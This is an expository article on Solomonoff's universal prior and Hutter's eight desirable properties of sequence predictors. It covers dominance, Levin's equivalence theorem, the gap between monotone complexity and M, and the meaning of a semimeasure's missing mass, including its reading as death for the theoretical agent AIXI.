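# Desirable properties of universal sequence predictors: dominance, the chain rule, convergence and self-optimisation

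## The prediction problem and the eight properties to check

Sequence prediction is the task of forecasting the next item in a series from the items before it, such as tomorrow's weather from past weather, tomorrow's share price from past prices, or the number that follows 1, 4, 9, 16. A universal sequence predictor is a single rule that should do this well for any series whose source could be described by a computer program. The subject draws on probability theory and the theory of computation. Its central object is a formula that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff developed in the early 1960s.

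No computer can evaluate that formula exactly, and it sums over infinitely many programs, so simpler related formulas are attractive. But we have to check whether each one still predicts well. *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Marcus Hutter, 2005) lists eight properties that a predictor may have and describes how some of them follow from others.

### A forecaster and an unknown source

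Hutter uses rain as an example. If 1 stands for a wet day and 0 for a dry one, the weather record is a sequence of 0s and 1s. The environment is the process that generates this record, and the probability measure $\mu$ describes it. On the morning of day $t$, the record is $x_{<t} = x_1 x_2 \ldots x_{t-1}$, and the true probability of rain that day is $\mu(1|x_{<t})$.

The forecaster does not know $\mu$ and uses only the record $x_{<t}$ to choose a number $\rho(1|x_{<t})$ for rain and a number $\rho(0|x_{<t})$ for a dry day. The day's weather then adds one digit to the record, and the forecaster predicts the next day. Over time, the forecaster's numbers should approach the true probabilities given by $\mu$.

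The only real restriction on $\mu$ is that it should be computable. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, doesn't assume that the days are independent or that the statistical properties of the process stay the same over time. An environment may be deterministic, putting probability 1 on a single infinite sequence. It may also combine deterministic and random parts, as in a sequence that Gács and Vitányi (2011) describe in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, whose even-numbered digits are those of π in binary and whose odd-numbered digits are random. Tom Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that computability is still an assumption about the world, and one that is hard to evaluate.

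The symbol that comes next is on-sequence, and every other symbol is off-sequence. A forecaster has to assign the right values to both. A rule that gives every symbol the value 1 is always right about the symbol that comes next, but it is useless because nobody knows beforehand which symbol that will be.

### Strings, measures and semimeasures

The forecaster needs probabilities for the next symbol, but the theory starts from probabilities for whole strings. A string is a finite row of symbols from a fixed finite alphabet, such as 0110, and $\epsilon$ stands for the empty string. A measure gives each string $x$ the probability that the infinite sequence starts with $x$. It satisfies

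$$\mu(\epsilon) = 1, \qquad \sum_a \mu(xa) = \mu(x),$$

where $a$ runs over the alphabet and $xa$ is $x$ with $a$ written after it. For a fair coin, $\lambda(x) = 2^{-n}$ for every string of length $n$. So 01 has probability 1/4, and its extensions 010 and 011 have 1/8 each.

For a semimeasure, the conditions become $\rho(\epsilon) \le 1$ and $\sum_a \rho(xa) \le \rho(x)$, so the probabilities of the one-symbol extensions of $x$ may sum to less than the probability of $x$. Suppose $\rho$ gives 1/4 to 01, 1/8 to 010 and 1/16 to 011. The missing 1/16 can be read as the probability that the sequence ends after 01.

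To get from strings to forecasts, divide:

$$\rho(a|x) = \frac{\rho(xa)}{\rho(x)}.$$

In the example above, the conditional prediction after 01 is 1/2 for a 0 and 1/4 for a 1, and the remaining 1/4 goes to neither.

### Machines fed with coin flips

A function is computable if a program can calculate its values to any desired accuracy, as it easily can for the fair-coin measure. A function is lower semicomputable (Hutter says "enumerable") if it meets a weaker condition. A program must produce estimates that never fall and that converge to the true value, but there may be no way to tell how far the estimates still have to rise. An example is the probability that a machine fed random bits ever prints a 1. We can estimate it by running more and more inputs for longer and longer and adding up the probabilities of those that have printed a 1, but an input that hasn't printed a 1 yet may still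 do so later.

The machines in question are monotone machines. A monotone machine is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, that reads its binary input from left to right without going back and never erases its output. It may run forever or stop writing after a few symbols.

Suppose a toy machine $T$ has three programs. On input 0 it writes 0000… forever, on input 10 it writes 010101… forever, and on input 11 it writes a single 1 and then stops writing. Let a fair coin supply the input, and let $M_T(x)$ be the probability that the output begins with $x$. Two programs give an output that begins with 0, so $M_T(0) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac34$. The probabilities of the two continuations, $M_T(00) = \tfrac12$ and $M_T(01) = \tfrac14$, sum to $M_T(0)$. But $M_T(1) = \tfrac14$, while $M_T(10)$ and $M_T(11)$ are both zero, because the machine writes nothing after the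 1. The theory needs semimeasures because machines can stop writing in this way.

A universal monotone machine $U$ can imitate every other monotone machine. For each machine $T$ there is a fixed prefix $r_T$ such that $U$, fed with $r_T$ followed by any program $p$, writes what $T$ would write on $p$. Solomonoff's universal prior $M$ is what the coin-flipping experiment yields on such a machine:

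$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum is over the programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, excluding any that extend a shorter program in the sum, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. $M$ is lower semicomputable because we can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ each time another one prints $x$.

A run of zeros shows how $M$ predicts. Some short program writes zeros for ever, and it contributes the same fixed positive amount to $M(0)$, $M(00)$, $M(000)$ and so on. These values never rise as the run gets longer, and they never fall below that amount, so they approach a positive limit. The ratio of each value to the one before it therefore tends to 1, and this ratio is the probability $M$ gives to another 0 coming next.

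$M$ depends on the choice of $U$, but for any two universal machines, the two versions of $M$ differ by at most a constant factor that is the same for all strings. Sterkenburg warns that this bound is weaker than it sounds, because for a given string, one can choose machines that make the factor arbitrarily large.

### Three ways to measure complexity

Much of the literature works with lengths instead of probabilities. The simplest translation is $KM(x) = -\log_2 M(x)$. In the toy machine, $KM(0) = \log_2(4/3)$, about 0.42 bits.

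Monotone complexity $Km(x)$ is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with $x$. It uses only that program, whereas $M(x)$ adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with $x$. In the toy machine, the shortest program for the string 0 is the input 0, so $Km(0)$ is 1 bit.

Prefix complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that writes $x$ and then halts, where the program must mark its own end. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, illustrates it with "the string of one million ones", which those few words describe completely, whereas a random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. For a string of $n$ ones, $Km$ allows the same program for every $n$, one that writes ones forever, while $K$ requires a program that stops after exactly $n$ ones, which takes roughly $\log_2 n$ bits for most $n$.

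Each length has a matching quantity for prediction: $M = 2^{-KM}$, $m = 2^{-Km}$ and $k = 2^{-K}$. The lengths satisfy $KM(x) \le Km(x) \le K(x)$, so $M$ is the largest quantity and $k$ the smallest. $Km$ exceeds $KM$ by at most about $2\log_2 Km$, and $K$ exceeds $KM$ by at most a term of the order of the logarithm of the string's length. Although the lengths are this close, $m$ and $k$ do not necessarily predict as well as $M$.

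### From Solomonoff to Hutter's list

Solomonoff circulated his basic ideas in a technical report of November 1960. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed four models of induction, one of which derives the prior probability of a sequence from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. "Few rigorous results are presented", he wrote in the abstract. Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, supplied the rigour. In a 1970 paper with Alexander Zvonkin, Levin introduced the framework of lower semicomputable semimeasures and showed that one of them dominates all the others. According to Gács and Vitányi, Solomonoff welcomed this framework but was bothered that $M$ is only a semimeasure, and he kept arguing for a normalised version. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that for every computable $\mu$ the expected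 squared errors of $M$'s predictions have a finite sum over all time, a theorem that justifies the whole approach. The list of eight properties first appeared at COLT, the yearly conference on computational learning theory, in Hutter (2003), *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity*, which used it to examine $m$ for binary sequences and left $m$'s off-sequence behaviour open. The journal version of 2005 extends the analysis to any finite alphabet and shows that off-sequence convergence can be very slow.

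### The eight properties

Let $b$ be the candidate predictor. It assigns each string $x$ a number $b(x) \ge 0$, which need not be a probability in any sense, and each possible next symbol $a$ a number $b(a|x)$. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the class of environments in which $b$ should succeed. This is usually the class of all computable measures, and sometimes the larger class of all lower semicomputable semimeasures.

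- Proximity: $b(x)$ is close to $M(x)$. Hutter leaves open what "close" means. A strict reading is that there are constants $a, c > 0$ with $a\,M(x) \le b(x) \le c\,M(x)$ for all $x$. Looser readings let the factor grow slowly with the complexity of the string.
- Dominance, which Hutter calls "universality": for each environment in the class, $b$ never falls below a fixed fraction of that environment's own probability. In symbols, for every $\nu \in \mathcal{M}$ there is a $c > 0$ with $b(x) \ge c\,\nu(x)$ for all $x$. The fraction may depend on the environment but not on the string.
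- Monotonicity: making a string longer never raises its value, $b(xa) \le b(x)$.
- Semimeasure: the extensions of a string together get no more than the string itself, $\sum_a b(xa) \le b(x)$, and $b(\epsilon) \le 1$.
- Chain rule: $b(xa) = b(a|x)\,b(x)$. If one computes $b(a|x)$ as a ratio, this holds by definition. It becomes a real condition when $b(a|x)$ has another origin, for example the shortest program that prints $a$ when it has access to $x$.
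- Lower semicomputability: a program can approximate $b(x)$ from below.
- Convergence: $b(a|x_{<t}) - \mu(a|x_{<t}) \to 0$ as $t \to \infty$, for every $\mu \in \mathcal{M}$ and every symbol $a$, whether on-sequence or off-sequence.
- Self-optimisation: decisions that rest on $b$ become as good as decisions that rest on $\mu$. In symbols, $l_t^{\Lambda_b} - l_t^{\Lambda_\mu} \to 0$, where $l_t^{\Lambda_b}$ is the expected loss on day $t$ of someone who acts on $b$.

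The last two need a little more explanation. Convergence comes in two strengths. It may hold with $\mu$-probability 1, or it may hold in mean sum, which is stronger and means that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\big[(b(a|x_{<t}) - \mu(a|x_{<t}))^2\big] \le c < \infty,$$

with $\mathbf{E}$ for the average over sequences that $\mu$ generates. A finite sum limits the number of bad forecasts. On average, the forecast misses by more than $\varepsilon$ at most $c/\varepsilon^2$ times, so with $c = 10$ there are at most 1000 days on which it is off by more than 0.1. The bound gives no hint of when those days fall. The size of $c$ matters too. Hutter counts 100 as reasonable and perhaps even $2^{30}$, but not $2^{500}$, since nobody could wait that long.

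Deciding whether to carry an umbrella illustrates self-optimisation. Carrying it gives a loss of 0.4 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home gives a loss of 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Someone who acts on $b$ picks the action with the smaller expected loss according to $b$, so they take the umbrella when the forecast probability of rain exceeds 0.4. The losses they actually incur, however, follow the true probabilities. A predictor is self-optimising if, in the long run, its user loses no more per day than a user who knows $\mu$.

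The goals of a predictor are convergence and self-optimisation. We cannot check convergence by observing the predictor, because that would require knowing $\mu$. We can observe its losses, but low losses so far prove nothing about other environments. In practice, we therefore assess a candidate by establishing the other properties, which concern the mathematical form of $b$, and deducing good performance from them.

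### What follows from what

Hutter collects four implications.

| If $b$ has… | …then $b$ also has |
|---|---|
| the semimeasure property | monotonicity |
| dominance, the semimeasure property and the chain rule | convergence, in mean sum |
| convergence | self-optimisation, of the same strength |
| lower semicomputability, the semimeasure property and dominance over all lower semicomputable semimeasures | proximity, within a constant factor |

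The second row is Solomonoff's theorem in general form, and the fourth is due to Levin. At least two of the arrows cannot be reversed. The function that equals 1 on every string is monotone, but it is not a semimeasure, because on a binary alphabet its values on the two one-symbol extensions of a string add up to 2. Doubling all the next-symbol values of a convergent predictor stops them from converging to the true probabilities but leaves every decision unchanged, because the choice of action depends only on the ratios between the values.

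Lower semicomputability is not used to derive good predictions. It matters for whether one can approximate the predictor, and for singling out $M$ (up to a constant factor) from other predictors. Proximity appears only in the right-hand column because it follows from other properties and nothing in the table follows from it, even though it looks the most like a guarantee of quality.

### Close on strings, far apart on forecasts

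A quantity close to $M$ may not predict well, even though $M$ does. A forecast is a ratio of two string values, so an error factor that looks harmless on each string can enter the ratio again at every step. Hutter notes that the literature, including the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, treated the closeness of two complexity measures as a sign that they predict about equally well.

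For example, let $b(x) = M(x)$ if $x$ is empty or ends in 0, and let $b(x) = \tfrac12 M(x)$ if $x$ ends in 1. Then $b$ is within a factor of two of $M$ on every string. It inherits dominance from $M$ with constants half as large, it is lower semicomputable, and it satisfies the chain rule if conditional values are defined as ratios. Suppose the weather is a fair coin, with 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. By Solomonoff's theorem, $M$'s forecast for rain tends to 1/2. But $b$ halves the value of every string that ends in rain, so its values for rain and a dry day tend to the proportion 1 to 2. When these are rescaled to sum to 1, the chance of rain is about 1/3, and more data will never correct this. With the umbrella losses from above, a user of $b$ eventually leaves the umbrella at home every day and loses 0.5 a day on average, while someone who knows the coin is fair carries it and loses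 0.4.

The function $b$ lacks the semimeasure property. It assigns $\tfrac12 M(x)$ to a long record $x$ that ends in a wet day, but about $\tfrac12 M(x)$ and $\tfrac14 M(x)$ to the record's two extensions, which together get about 1.5 times as much as the record. Although $b$ is not a serious candidate, the shortest-program quantity $m$ is, and it violates the same condition and can also fail in noisy environments.

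## Establishing dominance over the computable environments

The usual way to get dominance is to average. Take a list of candidate environments, finite or infinite, and give each environment $\nu$ a positive weight $w(\nu)$, so that the weights sum to at most 1. The mixture of these environments is

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(x).$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. This gives $\xi(x) \ge w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$ for every string $x$. The mixture therefore dominates every environment on the list, with that environment's weight as the constant.

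### What the constant costs

To see what such a constant means for forecasts, we need a way to score them. Under log loss, a forecaster who gave probability $p$ to the symbol that actually came loses $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is nothing for $p = 1$, 1 bit for $p = 1/2$ and 2 bits for $p = 1/4$. If the weights sum to 1, the product of the mixture's forecasts along a string $x$ is $\xi(x)$, so its total loss on $x$ is $-\log_2 \xi(x)$. Sterkenburg calls the excess over a rival's loss the regret, and derives a bound on it directly from dominance:

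$$-\log_2 \xi(x) - \big(-\log_2 \nu(x)\big) = \log_2 \frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)} \le -\log_2 w(\nu).$$

This holds on every sequence, whether or not $\nu$ generated it, and the bound does not grow with the length of the sequence.

Suppose a coin lands 1 with probability 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. A forecaster who does not know which probability is correct assigns them weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and then sees the sequence 1101.

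| P(1) | Weight | Probability of 1101 | Weight × probability | Regret (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 12/1024 | 3/1024 | −2.37 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 64/1024 | 32/1024 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 108/1024 | 27/1024 | 0.80 | 2 |

The fourth column adds up to $\xi(1101) = 62/1024$. The 3/4 coin fits the data best, and the mixture's regret against it is $\log_2(108/62)$, or 0.80 bits, which is below the 2 bits that the coin's weight allows. The regret against the 1/4 coin is negative because the mixture gave 1101 a higher probability than that coin did. The mixture's forecast for a 1 rises from 1/2 before the first toss to 37/62, or about 0.60, after 1101.

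The regret only gets close to 2 bits if the data keep favouring the 3/4 coin. After twenty 1s in a row, it is 1.999 bits. The mixture's total loss is then 10.3 bits and the 3/4 coin's is 8.3, so the average excess is about 0.1 bits per toss. This average shrinks with every further toss.

Small weights therefore add less loss than one might expect. If the true environment has a weight of one in a million, the mixture's total extra loss is at most about 20 bits, however long the sequence runs. It therefore makes sense to mix over very large classes.

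### Which class to dominate

No measure dominates all deterministic environments. Given any measure $b$ on binary strings, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which $b$ gives probability at most 1/2. Then $b(x_{1:n}) \le 2^{-n}$, where $x_{1:n}$ is the first $n$ symbols, while the deterministic environment that produces the sequence gives them probability 1, so $b$ does not dominate that environment. Dominating all computable environments is possible because there are only countably many programs, and every member of a countable class can be given a positive weight.

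Three classes come up in the literature, each contained in the next.

The smallest class consists of the computable sequences. To dominate one of them, $b(x_{1:n})$ must stay above some positive constant as $n$ grows. The shortest-program quantity $m$ meets this condition, but $k$ does not, even on a run of 1s, because $K$ grows without limit as the run gets longer.

The computable measures are harder to dominate. For example, a mixture of computable sequences alone doesn't dominate the fair coin. Such a mixture puts all its probability on countably many infinite sequences, which together have probability 0 under the fair coin. If the mixture were at least $c > 0$ times the fair coin on every string, the same would hold for sets of infinite sequences. But the set of all remaining sequences has probability 0 under the mixture and probability 1 under the fair coin.

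The largest class, the lower semicomputable semimeasures, adds no new measures, only functions with missing probability mass. Hutter (2005) points out in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that every lower semicomputable measure is computable. Its probabilities for all strings of length $n$ sum to 1, so lower estimates for all but one of the strings give an upper estimate for the remaining one.

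The mixture includes all lower semicomputable semimeasures because a program can list them. No program can list exactly the computable measures, but Levin showed how to list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, with repetitions. Roughly, the method runs every program that might be producing estimates and accepts a new estimate only if the semimeasure inequalities still hold. If the $i$-th item on this list has weight $2^{-K(i)}$, the mixture is itself lower semicomputable and belongs to the class it dominates. Hutter compared seven classes of measures and semimeasures, checking for each of the 49 ordered pairs whether some member of the first class dominates every member of the second. Of the seven, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest class dominated by a semimeasure that a program can approximate in even the weakest sense.

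Sterkenburg doubts that this is worth the trouble. Since the resulting predictor is not computable anyway, one could mix over the computable measures instead. That mixture is a proper measure, and its assumption that some computable measure generates the data seems more natural. The objection seems right if the goal is only dominance over the computable measures, since the regret bound doesn't require semimeasures. But the mixture is not lower semicomputable, so the theorem that singles out $M$ no longer applies.

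For both $M$ and the mixture with weights $2^{-K(i)}$, the dominance constant for an environment $\nu$ is about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$. So the regret against an environment that takes 500 bits to describe is at most about 500 bits. *Universal Semimeasures* (Hay, 2007) describes this as a penalty no larger than the rival predictor's complexity.

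### Levin's equivalence theorem

If a lower semicomputable semimeasure $b$ dominates all others, then $b$ is within a constant factor of $M$ by Levin's theorem, so there are constants $a, c > 0$ with $a\,M(x) \le b(x) \le c\,M(x)$ for all $x$.

Showing that $M$ itself dominates the class takes most of the work. It requires, for every lower semicomputable semimeasure $\nu$, a monotone machine $T$ that prints a string beginning with $x$ with probability $\nu(x)$ when its input comes from coin flips. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) gives a full proof, adapting a construction by A. R. Day. The machine computes rising estimates of $\nu$ and reserves inputs to match them. When the estimate for $x$ rises, it reserves more inputs for $x$, chosen from those that already make it print $x$ without its last symbol and are not yet reserved for any extension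 of that shorter string.

For example, suppose the first estimates for $\nu(0)$ and $\nu(1)$ are both 1/4. The machine prints a 0 on inputs that begin with 00 and a 1 on inputs that begin with 10. If the estimate for $\nu(0)$ later rises to 1/2, the machine also prints a 0 on inputs that begin with 01. If neither estimate rises again, inputs that begin with 11 never print anything, and they account for the missing mass of 1/4. The semimeasure inequality ensures that enough unassigned inputs remain to cover each increase.

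The universal machine simulates $T$ after some fixed prefix $r_T$, so $M(x) \ge 2^{-\ell(r_T)}\,\nu(x)$. The theorem follows because $M$ and $b$ are both lower semicomputable semimeasures, so each dominates the other. The dominance of $b$ over $M$ gives $a$, and that of $M$ over $b$ gives $c$.

$b$ must be both a semimeasure and lower semicomputable. The function that equals 1 on every string is lower semicomputable and dominates everything, but it is not a semimeasure, and no constant multiple of $M$ bounds it. To see why lower semicomputability is also needed, pick an infinite sequence $\omega$ that no program computes, and let $b$ be half of $M$ plus half of the environment that produces $\omega$ with certainty. This $b$ is a semimeasure and dominates whatever $M$ dominates, but it stays above 1/2 on the prefixes of $\omega$, where $M$ tends to 0.

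### Which definitions of the universal prior coincide

A universal prior is commonly defined in one of three ways: as the output distribution of Solomonoff's universal machine when its input is coin flips, as Levin's mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, or as any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. By Levin's theorem, these are equal up to constant factors. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter asked in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) whether the three definitions give exactly the same functions.

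The first two do, if we ignore the empty string. To get from a machine to a mixture, note that each program for $U$ consists of a prefix $r_i$ that selects a machine $T_i$, followed by a program for that machine. Grouping the programs by prefix gives

$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(r_i)}\,M_{T_i}(x),$$

which is a mixture with weights $2^{-\ell(r_i)}$. In the other direction, we build a universal machine whose prefixes have the right total probability. A component with weight 3/8, for instance, gets one prefix of length 2 and one of length 3, since $1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8$.

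The third definition covers more functions. Wood and colleagues show that Solomonoff's $M$ loses some mass after every string. Any program that prints $x$ can be prefixed with an instruction to stop after $n$ symbols, where $n$ is the length of $x$. The instruction takes $K(n)$ bits plus a constant, so the missing mass after $x$ is at least $c\,2^{-K(n)}\,M(x)$ for some fixed $c > 0$. Suppose we halve a dominant semimeasure's values on all strings of two or more symbols and set its values on the strings 0 and 1 to 1/2. The new function is still dominant, but it has no missing mass at the start, so it cannot be a universal mixture.

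*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) adopts this counterexample and relates it to machines. The altered function belongs to a machine that always prints a first symbol, so it cannot simulate a machine that prints nothing. Young's own result is that mixtures of universal mixtures form the same class of functions as the universal mixtures themselves. These mixtures of mixtures are meant to model learning from a collection of separate sequences, as language models do.

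Sterkenburg proves that the fair coin in the definition of $M$ can be replaced by any computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence positive probability, such as a coin that lands 1 nine times out of ten. The same class of priors results, as long as the machine's prefixes all have positive probability. This bears on the popular explanation that $M$ prefers simple strings because short programs have high probability. With a biased coin, a longer program can be more probable than a shorter one, so Sterkenburg reads the preference for short programs as an artefact of one way of writing $M$.

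The weights are just as flexible. Hutter had argued that the weights $2^{-K(i)}$ are optimal because, up to a constant, they are at least as large as any other permitted weights. Sterkenburg shows that every universal mixture has this advantage. Its list includes the mixture with weights $2^{-K(i)}$, which itself has some weight $W$. Splitting that item into its components adds $W \cdot 2^{-K(i)}$ to the weight of each $\nu_i$ without changing the function as a whole.

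These distinctions may not matter for prediction. The convergence proof relies on dominance, regardless of how the semimeasure was obtained, and Wood and colleagues leave open whether the smaller class has any advantage.

### How close the shortest program comes to M

Levin's theorem does not apply to $m = 2^{-Km}$, which is not a semimeasure, so we have to compare it with $M$ directly. $Km(x)$ is at least $KM(x)$ and exceeds it by at most $2\log_2 Km(x) + O(1)$, where $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on $x$. If $Km(x)$ is 1000 bits, the gap is at most about 20 bits plus the constant, so even without the constant, $M(x)$ could be about a million times $m(x)$.

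*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives a slightly different form of the bound, in which the number of bits needed to describe $KM(x)$ replaces the logarithmic term. This form suggests the proof. If no string in a set is the beginning of another, their values of $M$ sum to at most 1, so at most $2^k$ of them can have $M(x) > 2^{-k}$. Given $k$, a program can list such strings as it finds them, and $k$ more bits are enough to identify one.

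On typical data the gap is much smaller. Let $\mu$ be a computable measure, and divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the strings of length $n$, so that $x$ gets a piece of length $\mu(x)$. About $-\log_2 \mu(x)$ binary digits are enough to point into that piece, and a program that contains a description of $\mu$ can work out the pieces and read off $x$. Hence

$$Km(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu) + O(1).$$

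This also shows that $m$ dominates every computable measure. The argument fails for semimeasures that are only lower semicomputable, because the boundaries of the pieces keep moving as the estimates rise.

Now call a sequence $\omega$ random with respect to $\mu$ if there is a $c$ with $M(\omega_{1:n}) \le c\,\mu(\omega_{1:n})$ for all $n$. A sequence drawn from $\mu$ has this property with probability 1. For such a sequence, $-\log_2 \mu(\omega_{1:n})$ is at most $KM(\omega_{1:n}) + \log_2 c$, and the inequality above then gives

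$$Km(\omega_{1:n}) \le KM(\omega_{1:n}) + \log_2 c + K(\mu) + O(1).$$

So the gap stays below a constant along the whole sequence, although the constant depends on the sequence. This result is Levin's.

Levin conjectured that the gap is bounded for all sequences. This was plausible because, for programs that halt, $K(x)$ agrees up to a constant with minus the logarithm of the probability that a random program prints exactly $x$. In 1983 Péter Gács disproved the conjecture by showing that for every $c$, infinitely many strings have a gap of at least $c$. Hutter adds that with an infinite alphabet the gap can grow logarithmically. The argument uses Gács's theorem that if a bound $g(n)$ on the gap for strings of length $n$ never decreases and a program can approximate it from above, then it must be at least $K(n)$ up to a constant. A bound of $\log_2 n$ plus a constant would then make the sum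 of $2^{-K(n)}$ over all $n$ at least a multiple of $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \ldots$, which is infinite, but the sum is at most 1. Day's 2011 paper *Increasing the gap between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* improved Gács's lower bound.

It follows that $m$ does not dominate $M$, so it does not dominate all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Hutter doesn't consider this a problem in practice, since it seems a mild assumption that the true environment is a computable measure.

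### The choice of machine

An example shows how badly a poor choice of universal machine can delay learning. Take a universal machine $U$ and build another, $U'$, that copies its input to its output unless the input begins with 1000 zeros. In that case, $U'$ runs $U$ on whatever follows the zeros. $U'$ can imitate every machine that $U$ can, so it is universal. But suppose it rains every day. The prior that belongs to $U'$ gives $n$ wet days the probability

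$$M'(1^n) = 2^{-n} + 2^{-1000}\,M(1^n),$$

where $1^n$ is a run of $n$ ones. For roughly the first thousand days the first term is much the larger, and the forecast for rain stays near 1/2. Only after almost three years of unbroken rain does the forecast move towards 1. Replacing 1000 by a million would delay this by a few thousand years.

The standard reply is that the delay adds at most about 1000 bits, however long the sequence gets. Sterkenburg grants that for two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol converge as a sequence gets longer. But for any two of these priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

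A more practical reply is that nobody would choose a machine like $U'$. Hay judges that the constants are not pathological, and that "sufficiently long" means something like $2^{20}$ bits, about a million. Next week's weather is too short a sequence by this standard, but a whole country's temperature and pressure readings are probably long enough. Hay's estimate seems plausible for machines that people would naturally write down, but there is no theorem establishing which machines are natural.

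Averaging over all universal machines still leaves an arbitrary choice, because the weights on the machines are as arbitrary as the choice of a single machine. By Young's theorem, the average is another ordinary universal prior. Sterkenburg argues that any case for one particular machine will look like a case for a particular inductive bias, an assumption about what sort of data to expect. Dominance cannot determine which assumption to make, because the prior for $U'$ is dominant too.

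## Getting next-symbol probabilities: additivity, normalisation and the chain rule

Dominance concerns the probabilities of whole strings, but a forecaster needs the probability of the next symbol. This is the probability of the extended string divided by the probability of the string seen so far. *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability* (Campbell, 2013) gives an example in which a predictor assigns 0.6 to the string 010, 0.3 to 0100 and 0.1 to 0101. If 1 means rain and 0 means a dry day, the forecast after 010 is 0.3/0.6 = 1/2 for a dry day and 0.1/0.6 = 1/6 for rain. These add up to only 2/3, and it isn't obvious whether the forecaster should report the missing 1/3, divide it between the two outcomes or ignore it.

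### Why M loses mass

$M$ loses some mass after every string, because some programs print that string and then stop. So its forecasts for the possible next symbols always sum to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper measures, so we can't just throw out the programs that stop. When $M$ is approximated on a real computer, the gap between the sum and 1 looks even larger, because some programs haven't had time to print their next symbol.

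Hay gives an example where we can calculate the lost probability exactly. At each step, a process flips two fair coins. It writes a 0 if the first lands heads, writes a 1 if both land tails, and otherwise stops for good. The next symbol is therefore 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4, and the sequence ends with probability 1/4. The probability that the sequence starts with a string $x$ containing $i$ zeros and $j$ ones is $\nu(x) = 2^{-i}4^{-j}$, and the probability that it is exactly $x$ is $\nu(x)/4$. All strings of length $n$ together have probability $(3/4)^n$. After ten symbols this is under 6%, and the rest belongs to sequences that have already ended.

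This works in general. Hay proves that every semimeasure with $\nu(\epsilon) = 1$ corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure on the finite and infinite sequences taken together. The probability of the single finite sequence $x$ is

$$\nu(x) - \sum_a \nu(xa).$$

So mathematically, the mass is missing only if we insist that all sequences are infinite. What this mass means for a forecaster is a separate question with several answers.

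### The sequence ends, or the agent dies

Read most literally, the missing mass is the probability that the sequence will end. Campbell imagines a black box that has fallen to Earth and stamps 0s and 1s onto a tape. Nobody knows what is inside, so it may well stop one day, and a forecaster should give probabilities to 0, 1 and no further symbol. On this view, $M$ already gives the right kind of forecast, and sharing out the missing mass destroys information. Hay's work supports part of this view. It defines a stronger form of dominance, which also requires $b$'s probability that the sequence ends at $x$ to be at least a fixed fraction of $\nu$'s. The universal mixtures satisfy this condition, but a proper measure can't, because it gives zero probability to the sequence ending.

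Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the end of the sequence as the death of an agent. They study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which uses a version of $M$ to choose the actions with the highest expected total reward. At each step the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. If the environment returns nothing, the agent can't act again, so they define the probability of death at that step as the missing mass. They prove that every plan has the same value as it would under a proper measure with an extra state that the agent can't leave and where every reward is 0.

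Nobody chose that 0. It is there because the formula for expected reward adds up only the rewards that arrive. It can matter a great deal, as an environment from Wyeth and Hutter shows. Action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time there is a chance of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ counts $2^{-t}$ times its size. Always choosing action 1 is then worth 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth

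$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 = \tfrac23.$$

The agent chooses the safe action. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, they become −2 and −1. In an environment that never ends, this would lower the value of every plan by 3 and keep their order the same. But here action 1 is now worth −2 and action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent takes the risk, because death is still worth 0 and both rewards are now negative. In general, Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some action has a positive expected return, and seeks it if all rewards are negative.

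Each new symbol shifts the odds away from a source that can stop and towards a version of it that never does, which also affects Campbell's three-way forecasts. Compare Hay's two-coin source with a source that has the same proportions but never stops, giving 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. Each new symbol favours the second source by a factor of 4/3, so after 20 symbols the odds have moved by a factor of about 315. Only a stop could favour Hay's source, and after a stop there is nothing left to forecast. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As long as AIXI survives, its belief in a risky environment can only fall relative to its belief in the version with the risk removed. If the risk-removed version is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually takes goes to zero, though it may still predict that jumping off a cliff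 would kill it, provided it has never jumped.

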